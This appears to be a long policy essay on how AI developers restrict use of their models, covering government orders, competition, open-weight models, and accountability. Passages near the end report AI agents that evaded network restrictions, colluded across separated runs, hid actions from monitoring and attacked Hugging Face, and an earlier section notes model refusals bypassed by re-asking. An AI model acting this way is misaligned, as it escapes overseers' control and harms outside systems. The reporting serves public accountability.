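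Punishing a supplier for banning certain uses makes the ban more expensive for that company and warns others that may be considering one. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It kept the bans anyway, which is the clearest case so far of a developer maintaining a restriction on use at serious risk to its business. The company also gained from the dispute. Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision, and the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. A smaller developer that relied on defence work might not have survived long enough to benefit from any public support.

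The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also gives developers an incentive not to train models to respect their restrictions, even though training is the most reliable way to enforce them. The majority treated that training as the manipulation that justified the designation, so a company that wants government business may decide to keep its restrictions only in writing, where it can't easily enforce them. Even that might not help, since the Pentagon also objected to the contract terms.

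When the government dictates whom a company may serve, its order overrides the company's own rules wherever the two conflict. Anthropic's policies allowed a researcher in Canada to use Fable 5, but they couldn't authorise access that the law prohibited. Anthropic could choose only how to comply. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, the Act could also have forced Anthropic to provide a service that its rules prohibited.

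The government could use this power so easily because Anthropic hosts the models. An official who can give the host orders can have a model withdrawn everywhere within hours. The copy of Claude on the Pentagon's own systems was much safer from interference because Anthropic could not switch it off.

### Users abroad

People outside the United States had no say in Anthropic's rules or in the order that overrode them. They do not vote in American elections, and their governments had no formal role in the decision. American customers could at least lobby their government. The best protection for customers abroad in June was that Anthropic had cut off American customers too. If the company had been able to check citizenship quickly, it could have restored service to Americans while foreigners waited, and there would have been less pressure to withdraw the order.

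The practical damage was probably limited. Few businesses could have rebuilt a product around Fable 5 in the three days before the letter, and the letter did not name Anthropic's older models. A similar order against a model in use for two years would be much more serious. The software firm in Nairobi might have to move its triage tool to a different model within hours, before anyone had tested whether the new one recognised pneumonia in infants. The firm could reduce this risk by testing a backup model in advance, preferably one from a supplier outside the United States or an open-weight model that it ran itself.

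People abroad also had less at stake in the Pentagon dispute than its publicity suggested. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would protect them as much as anyone, but its ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans. The same policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, so Anthropic could have won in both courts without protecting the patient in Nairobi from mass surveillance.

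## How competition and open-weight models weaken company rules

Competitors can make a developer's rule expensive to keep by selling what it forbids. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Once anyone can download a comparable open-weight model, a developer's restriction may prevent very little, even if the developer keeps it.

### Why each developer is tempted to sell

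Two hypothetical developers, A and B, could each sell unrestricted access to a model that writes working exploits. Each earns $6 million a month from its other business. The figures in this example are invented to illustrate the incentives.

Two competing companies each earn $6 million if neither sells the capability. If only one sells it, that company earns an extra $5 million, including $2 million of business taken from its competitor. Some buyers are criminals, and their attacks cost each company $3 million in damage and lost customers. The seller ends up with $8 million (6 + 5 − 3) and the other company with $1 million (6 − 2 − 3). If both sell, each earns an extra $3 million, but the attacks double and cost each company $6 million, so each ends up with $3 million.

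| Monthly profit in $ million (A's first, then B's) | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A sells | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Company A earns $2 million more by selling the capability than by restricting it, whatever company B does. B is in the same position, so both sell and earn $3 million each, although they would earn $6 million each if both restricted it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and companies can face it even if they sincerely wish nobody sold the capability.

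An extra cost of $3 million can change the result, depending on who has to bear it:

| Who bears the extra cost | A's profit if B restricts | A's profit if B sells |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Restrict 6, sell 8 | Restrict 1, sell 3 |
| Reputation: a seller whose competitor restricts | Restrict 6, sell 5 | Restrict 1, sell 3 |
| Liability: every seller | Restrict 6, sell 5 | Restrict 1, sell 0 |
| Shared threat: both companies, if either sells | Restrict 6, sell 5 | Restrict −2, sell 0 |

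A company's reputation here depends on how it compares with its competitors. Customers and employees punish company A for selling while company B holds back, so A restricts sales as long as B does. If B starts selling, A no longer looks worse than B and sells too. A norm that depends on reputation can therefore last for years and then collapse quickly.

Liability holds up better under competition. If every seller faces, say, a one-in-ten chance each month of a $30 million judgment, seller A does better by restricting whatever seller B does. But victims have to show which model the attacker used, and that may be difficult.

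Two competing companies might share a threat, such as a government suspending both their models after a serious attack. Each then has a reason to restrict access if it trusts the other to do the same. If one company expects the other to sell anyway, it faces the suspension either way and has a reason to sell too, so that it earns revenue before then.

The companies also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each restricts until the other sells, and sells from then on. If A sells now, it gains $2 million this month but loses $3 million in every later month. If *p* is the chance that the contest continues for another month, restricting earns A at least as much as selling when 6/(1 − *p*) is at least 8 + 3*p*/(1 − *p*), or when *p* is at least 0.4.

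That condition is not demanding, but it assumes that B would notice the sale, and outsiders rarely see a developer's contracts with large customers. A company that expects its next model to decide who dominates the market may also ignore what it would lose in later months.

In 2026, developers of cyber models were less tempted than A and B, because they could sell the capability to vetted defenders and a safeguarded version to everyone else. The dilemma is worse when a rule requires a company to stop altogether.

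### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

From 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

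Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models. In the payoff table, a developer that pauses alone gets a payoff of 1, and the attacks still happen.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out its safety goals.

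Critics thought Anthropic had given up the one promise that could have stopped it. Chris Painter of the testing organisation METR told TIME that the company was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, so the change was less abrupt than some headlines suggested. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

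Anthropic's reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every developer adopts it and waits for the rest, nobody pauses. The old pledge would have mattered most when competitors were close behind, which is when the new policy releases Anthropic from it. One can reply that a promise the company would have broken under pressure was worth little, and that it is better to say so in advance. Either way, the pledge did not hold when keeping it would hurt Anthropic. That same week, Anthropic kept its two bans on military uses even though doing so hurt the company.

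### OpenAI, SpaceX and Cursor

Some rules survive competition because they help the company that enforces them. Programmers use Cursor to write code with models from several developers. In August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had absorbed OpenAI's rival xAI earlier that year, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor.

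OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed cutting off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, the longest notice its contract allowed, and ruled out supplying future models in the meantime. The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed hands. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. OpenAI added that it had to make sure customers used Astra, its coming model, within the rules.

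These are good reasons to distrust a business partner, but they also suit OpenAI, which sells a competing tool, Codex. The market-research firm IDC wrote in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models*. He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, so the immediate damage was limited.

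The decision would have ended SpaceX's role as the intermediary, and with it SpaceX's contractual access to new models. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by buying API access themselves, so the decision was hardly aimed at what individual programmers might do with the models. OpenAI's usage policy already forbids competitors from training on its outputs, so a safety argument and a commercial one supported the same action here.

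OpenAI extended its 12 November deadline for cutting off access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, reports that the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said that the agreement strengthened protections around the use of its models and their outputs, and that technical progress by the two teams had made it possible.

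Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, and OpenAI gave little detail about the protections. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays unconfirmed guesses by TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its planned stock-market listing and that SpaceX may hope to rent it data centres.

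OpenAI may have used the threat of withdrawal to get the protections it wanted, and it may also have decided that losing a popular tool would hurt it too much. In August it could not trust SpaceX with its older models for longer than the notice period, but in December it supplied SpaceX with its best ones. Without seeing the agreement's terms, outsiders can't tell how much of that change came from better safeguards.

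### When a comparable model is free to download

A restriction on a hosted model works only while the people it excludes have no good substitute. Suppose a third company publishes an open-weight model that writes exploits as well as A's and B's models do. A criminal whom A turns away can run that model instead. The attacks then cost A and B $6 million a month each whether or not they restrict the capability, so restricting it loses them sales and prevents almost no attacks.

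An open model can substitute for a hosted one if it is good enough for the task, even if it is worse at other things. A fraudster who wants persuasive emails may have had a substitute for years, but someone trying to break into a well-defended bank may still have none.

A company's restriction can still be worth keeping after a substitute for its product becomes available. It keeps the product out of uses the company objects to, and it binds customers who want that particular product. But it no longer denies the capability to someone determined to get it, so it matters how long the substitute takes to arrive.

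Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, and counted the time since then as the lag.

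The "not significantly better" test is generous to open models. Because the benchmark scores are uncertain, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of them. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. If they had required the open model to score higher in their main estimate, the average lag would have been six months.

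The difference in scores averaged 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro followed three days later with 159.4.

Epoch gives two reasons why open models may lag by more than it estimates. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and leading companies do not always release their best models. The lag also varies by skill. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

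For restricted cyber models, a test of hacking ability is more relevant than a general index. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published such a test in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models and estimated a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025.

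In the first of two kinds of test, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suited an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. For long attacks, a lag of "four to seven months" therefore fits GLM-5.2 much better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

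The simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly.

The models' own safeguards made little difference. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, AISI just asked again. Cost was not an obstacle either, since at the developers' advertised prices a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

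All the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI counts among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, June 2026) reported AISI's warning that open models might soon have abilities like those of Mythos. A simple projection of four to seven months from the announcement of Mythos Preview would put that point between early August and early November.

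A later test suggests catching up was harder than that. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, on a benchmark built from 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but scored far below the leading American models and failed at the hardest exploits. It also helped with offensive work without any resistance.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If so, restricted access could lengthen the delay, because a competitor can't train on the answers of a model it isn't allowed to query. This is still speculative.

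### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI calls the lag "preparation time". A temporary restriction can be useful if defenders with early access find and fix flaws before the same abilities reach everyone else. Project Glasswing was based on this idea.

The value of the delay depends on how quickly people fix flaws. The roughly 9,300 patches for flaws that Anthropic and its partners had found by October 2026 amount to about 1,500 a month. At that pace, people would make 6,000 to 11,000 patches in four to seven months, so most of the 33,000 serious flaws already known would probably still be unpatched when a comparable free model arrived.

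A patch also protects only the people who install it. Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then look for computers that still run the old version. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year gains little from a four-month head start.

Even so, a few thousand repairs can prevent a lot of damage if defenders first fix the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used software. A short delay is a good reason to restrict access when those who still have it use the time well, but a poor reason for a rule that only postpones the same harm, such as a ban on producing fake reviews, because defenders have nothing to repair in the meantime.

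Open-weight models help defenders too. As AISI notes, an organisation can run one without sending its data to a developer, and nobody else can change or withdraw it. An open-weight model may be the only practical option for a security team that the restricted programmes turned down, or for one in a country they do not cover.

### What an open-weight licence can still require

A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach conditions through a licence. Meta's Llama licences require users to follow an acceptable use policy, display the words "Built with Llama" and pass the licence on with any copy. A company with more than 700 million monthly users must also ask Meta for separate permission. Some licences go further and require anyone who modifies a model to impose the original restrictions on the next user, as a flow-down term does.

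In 2024, open-weight developers tended to forbid somewhat less than closed ones. Neumann and Jones (2024), in *PRISM*, sorted the policies in Klyman's collection by type of developer. Closed developers averaged 5.23 rules on malicious and illegal activities, and open ones averaged 4.46. For misinformation and deception, the averages were 3.41 and 2.69. But open developers averaged twice as many rules on sensitive and high-risk uses (2.23 against 1.11). The differences are modest, and it is easy to write many rules if nobody can check whether users follow them.

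The developer of an open-weight model usually can't cut off a user who breaks its rules. It may not know who has the model, since users can copy the file from one another. If it discovers a breach, it has to identify the user and persuade a court with jurisdiction to act. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects model weights, which could matter against someone who never accepted the licence. A judgment would come long after the harm, and the defendant might still have the model.

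These licences work better against large companies. A phone maker with millions of customers can't easily hide which model it uses, and its lawyers will read the conditions. A cloud provider that runs an open-weight model for customers can also monitor their use and close their accounts, as it can with any hosted model. The people most likely to ignore the licence are those who run the model on their own machines and want to hide how they use it.

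Neumann and Jones suggest a technical remedy in which the developer supplies separate filters to screen requests and answers. Users who failed to keep the filters up to date would lose their licence, and the model would stop working. This could get careful businesses to update their filters, but someone with the weights and some skill could probably remove the licence check.

Many of the leading open-weight models do not restrict use. Epoch classifies Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as "unrestricted", so their developers would have no ban to enforce even if they could monitor every user.

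### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to control dangers that single companies had reason to neglect. Two American programmes had very different results.

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant, and the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose codes of practice covered pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours. Every member had to adopt the codes.

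Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that American plants had to report to the federal government from 1987 to 1996, which let them follow members and non-members before and after the programme began. They weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

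Companies with worse pollution records were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that the programme gave poor performers a respectable label without making them change. In the period they studied, members reported their own progress, no outsider had to verify the reports, and the association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

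Companies chose whether to belong, so some unmeasured difference between members and others could explain part of the result. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), however, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. Members may have done better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while slightly higher emissions do not.

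American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees (1994) studied it in *Hostages of Each Other*, using interviews and documents from the industry. The companies were hostages in the sense that another serious accident at any plant might have ended nuclear power for all of them.

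INPO sent teams of experienced staff, some on loan from other companies, to inspect each plant and grade it. It kept the grades from the public but revealed them at a yearly meeting of the chief executives, where a bad grade was humiliating. Insurers also took an interest in the results.

Peer pressure alone did not always get plants to improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner changed little. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management in a letter to its board, and senior executives left. Rees argues that INPO's authority depended partly on the regulator behind it.

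Nuclear plants improved considerably in the 1980s and had far fewer emergency shutdowns, but Rees's case study can't show how much of this INPO caused. Every company with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, so he had no non-members to compare them with, and the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time. His evidence is stronger on how INPO changed managers' behaviour than on how much it improved the plants' performance.

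| Condition | Responsible Care, as King and Lenox studied it | INPO | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | For accidents, less for pollution | Very much | Sometimes |
| Outsiders or peers inspect every member | No | Yes | No |
| Members have little to gain by undercutting each other | No | Yes | No |
| Somebody can punish a member that ignores the rules | In theory | Yes, mainly the regulator | For some published promises, under state law |
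| Everyone who could cause the harm takes part | No | Yes | No |

Frontier AI companies are few enough to watch each other closely, which is an advantage over the chemical industry. But one company's failure harms the others less than it would in the nuclear industry. When the government made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026, OpenAI's stayed available, and customers could switch to them. Most electricity companies in the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor and did not lose customers to a neighbour that spent less on staff training.

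A shared inspectorate could fill part of the gap. The companies that signed the White House accord promised external audits, but separate audits would not produce comparable grades that could embarrass the chief executives of companies that scored poorly. Insurers could also require inspections before covering a developer, as they have in other dangerous industries.

It is harder to determine who should belong to an industry body for AI than it was for nuclear power. In 1979 nobody could run a US power reactor without a federal licence, so the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) knew exactly whom it had to recruit. Anyone with enough hardware can run the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and its developer is not part of any joint commitment the American companies have made about restricted access.

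## Who holds the rule-makers to account

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decide for themselves who may use their strongest cyber models, and they write many of the rules for testing those models in their own laboratories. An American nuclear plant, by contrast, answers to a federal regulator as well as to its peers. Whether it is acceptable for AI companies to make these decisions themselves depends partly on what a company can do better than a public authority, and partly on who can correct its mistakes.

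### What a developer knows and can do

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) sets out the developers' case, drawn mainly from essays by Dario Amodei and from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, before arguing against it. A developer designs the training and runs the first tests, so it usually learns before anyone else what a new model can do and how it fails. The developer can hold back a dangerous ability before it spreads, while a bank or hospital that buys the model later might not notice the danger in time. In arguing for structured access, Shevlane adds that a company that hosts its model can withdraw it. The company can also close an attacker's account within hours, without the notice and hearing that a public authority might have to give first.

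Wang somewhat overstates how much authority Amodei claims for developers. Amodei wants frontier models tested and audited, and somebody to block or reverse releases that fall short of safety standards. If a public authority did this, developers would have less power than they have now.

Developers tend to be the first to know what their models can do, but they may know much less about their safeguards. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, the testing organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for a pilot review. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for OpenAI's agents to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring system. They also found that agents in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, might be able to get past security limits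 and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not checked the repairs.

The argument from speed holds only if the developer notices the problem. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took days to find out. OpenAI can withdraw a careless customer's access, but no customer can stop OpenAI from testing a model carelessly.

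### The objections to private authority

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that the organisation that builds a system should not be the only one to decide whether it is safe enough. They distinguish the ability to build a system, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. Companies now build systems and decide whether they are safe enough. Independent evaluators can inspect systems and give warnings, but cannot stop them. Governments can regulate, but only within their borders.

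A developer has an interest in judging its own product leniently, though it does not always do so. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical even though the rating brought tighter safeguards and a slower release. But if OpenAI had chosen a lower rating, outsiders would have found it hard to show that the rating was wrong.

The US government stopped two of Anthropic's models in June, so Rosenbacke and colleagues go a little too far in saying that outsiders cannot stop anything. But the government used an export-control power designed for other purposes, and nobody else had a comparable power over the same release.

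Wang's main objection is that Anthropic, though it may understand Claude better than a clinic does, doesn't know the clinic's patients, its legal duties or who is on shift. Anthropic also doesn't bear most of the consequences of a bad decision there, which Wang calls "authority without consequence".

A developer that restricts access also decides who gains an advantage. Speaking for OpenAI, Sasha Baker complained that a company should not be the sole judge of who gets its tools. The complaint was aimed at a competitor, but it applies to both companies. Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, were among the first partners in Project Glasswing. Their software is so widely used that any sensible list would include them, so their selection need not be favouritism. But an outsider could not tell whether favouritism played a part without seeing how Anthropic compared them with the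 companies it passed over.

Foreign governments hold developers to account for some of their conduct. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and the European Union imposes duties on developers wherever they are based. Critics' claim that developers answer to nobody abroad is more accurate about access, because none of those duties determines which foreign electricity company should get Mythos.

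### Four standards, applied to a refusal

Lawyers have studied similar problems in other fields. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart examine bodies that regulate across borders without being states, from committees of bank supervisors to private organisations that write technical standards. Such bodies often escape the rules that make a national agency explain its decisions. The paper collects the standards that courts, governments and the bodies themselves have begun to apply instead, including participation, transparency, giving reasons and review.

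Suppose Anthropic refused a Kenyan electricity company's October application for Specialized Access, the tier for organisations that test systems such as power grids.

*Participation* means that people affected by a decision can comment on the rules and present their own case. The company could describe itself when it applied, but had no part in choosing the criteria. Established partners have more influence. ReliaQuest, for example, agreed to help OpenAI develop safety standards when it joined Daybreak. The US government and Anthropic jointly review applicants for Specialized Access, but Kenya's energy regulator, which is responsible for the grid, has no such role.

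The second standard is *reasons*, which OpenAI cannot always give a rejected Daybreak applicant. There is a reasonable case for withholding some details, since they might teach an intruder how to pass next time. But a company could still tell an honest applicant whether the problem was its identity, its security or its reason for wanting the model. The Kenyan firm could address at least two of those.

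*Transparency* is better, though uneven. Both companies publish their tiers and describe who may apply for each. OpenAI also publishes how often a model completes dangerous requests at different levels of access. Neither company publishes enough about its criteria for applicants to predict whether they will be approved.

The programmes do worst on *review*, the chance to have someone else reconsider the decision. As with closed accounts, an applicant can only ask the company that refused it to reconsider. A court would be unlikely to help the Kenyan electricity company, since a business can generally choose its customers. Anthropic argued in California that the Pentagon should have let it respond before labelling it a security risk, and the judge agreed. That protection comes from the Constitution, which binds the government but not private companies, so the electricity company cannot claim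 it against Anthropic.

An independent reviewer can check a decision without making the reasons for it public. In the early 2000s the UN Security Council kept a list of people whose assets every country had to freeze because of suspected links to al-Qaeda or the Taliban. Many could not find out why they were listed and had no independent body to ask. After European courts objected, the Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal, using confidential evidence when governments were willing to share it. An ombudsperson for restricted models could do much the same without revealing to attackers how the screening works.

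A developer might reply that, as a software company, it owes a disappointed customer no hearing. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart acknowledge that national law tends to treat private bodies as clubs that can set their own rules. The developer's argument is convincing when the customer can go elsewhere, but weaker when the product is the best available means of protecting a power grid and the company chooses its users together with a government. An open-weight model as good as Mythos would strengthen the argument again, so a formal right of review may be justified only for the newest models.

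### Who was left out

Anthropic kept most of Glasswing's membership secret, so outsiders cannot list the organisations it passed over. However, Anthropic's and OpenAI's criteria show which kinds of applicant were at a disadvantage.

Glasswing's well-known launch partners were all American. Anthropic added organisations in other countries in June, but it estimated that for most of the new partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on Kenya's entire grid would affect fewer than 60 million, and one on Portugal's about 11 million. Anthropic did not present the figure as a minimum requirement, but ranking organisations by the number of people at risk puts those in small countries near the bottom, even if their hospitals are just as easy to break into.

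OpenAI's programme excluded fewer defenders at the entry level but still kept the strongest tools from most defenders. Those who complained about the limits on Daybreak Blue had already passed its checks, and individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red.

Some organisations that maintain critical software had access to Mythos from April, but many of the volunteers who maintain open-source software belong to no organisation, and individuals could not apply for the model until October. In the meantime, Anthropic and its partners were using it to find flaws in open-source code. A maintainer without access could therefore receive a list of flaws and have to check and repair them without the tool that had found them.

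Academic researchers can apply to some of the same tiers as other individuals, but these programmes are poorly suited to the many who want to study the models themselves. OpenAI limits Daybreak to a customer's internal security work, so a study of how well Daybreak's screening works might break the terms of access.

### Hugging Face and the missing contract

Usage policies are rules for customers. Anthropic holds a customer responsible for what its agents do, and a company whose agents broke into someone else's computers could expect to lose its account. A developer that runs the same kind of agent in its own laboratory has no supplier to cut off its access. Its conduct falls under general law, a few new AI statutes, and commitments it has mostly written itself.

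OpenAI's testing in 2026 shows why the difference matters. A UN scientific panel, as summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, found that agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions between May and July and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. When OpenAI rebuilt the service they had been using and wiped their message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, after the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

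Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. It also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody has confirmed that these incidents were attacks on outsiders.

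California makes two claims, and neither depends on a law about AI. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly saying it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure, isolated environments. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

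OpenAI's assurances therefore matter in this case even though it made them to the public and not in a contract. California has to show that people were likely to be deceived about the safeguards OpenAI described, not that OpenAI owed those safeguards to anyone. This standard gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but it also rewards a company that promises very little, since a prosecutor would have less to compare with its conduct.

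The second claim, public nuisance, does not require a promise. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something a community or many people share, such as clean air or a safe road. In 2017 a California appeals court partly upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes decades earlier. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this harm outweighs the tests' social value. This is a newer use of the doctrine than the lead paint case, and a judge may question how many people the tests put at risk.

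International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted 80 episodes as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the judge counted every misleading statement or every person it reached. A court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties in either case.

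No court has ruled on the claims. An OpenAI spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Anthropic did find four incidents of its own after searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The problem at other laboratories suggests that a remedy against OpenAI alone would be incomplete, but it does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care.

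Four days before Bonta sued, a group of non-profit organisations including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite a false report that an AI model made to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs are in a weaker position than the state because they must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and they cannot collect civil penalties.

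Both suits also depend on information that the companies hold. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions from Bonta's office, which has asked members of the public to come forward with what they know. A Californian court serves Californians first, so although the agents allegedly also entered Australian government websites, Australia would have to pursue its own complaint.

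### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised independent evaluators permanent access equal to an employee's. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations it called "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the plan to its commitments under the White House accord.

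| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training by reward | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
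| Goodfire | Training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

These assessors will see far more than a journalist or an ordinary customer could, but much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

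That rule is awkward for an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet. It expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

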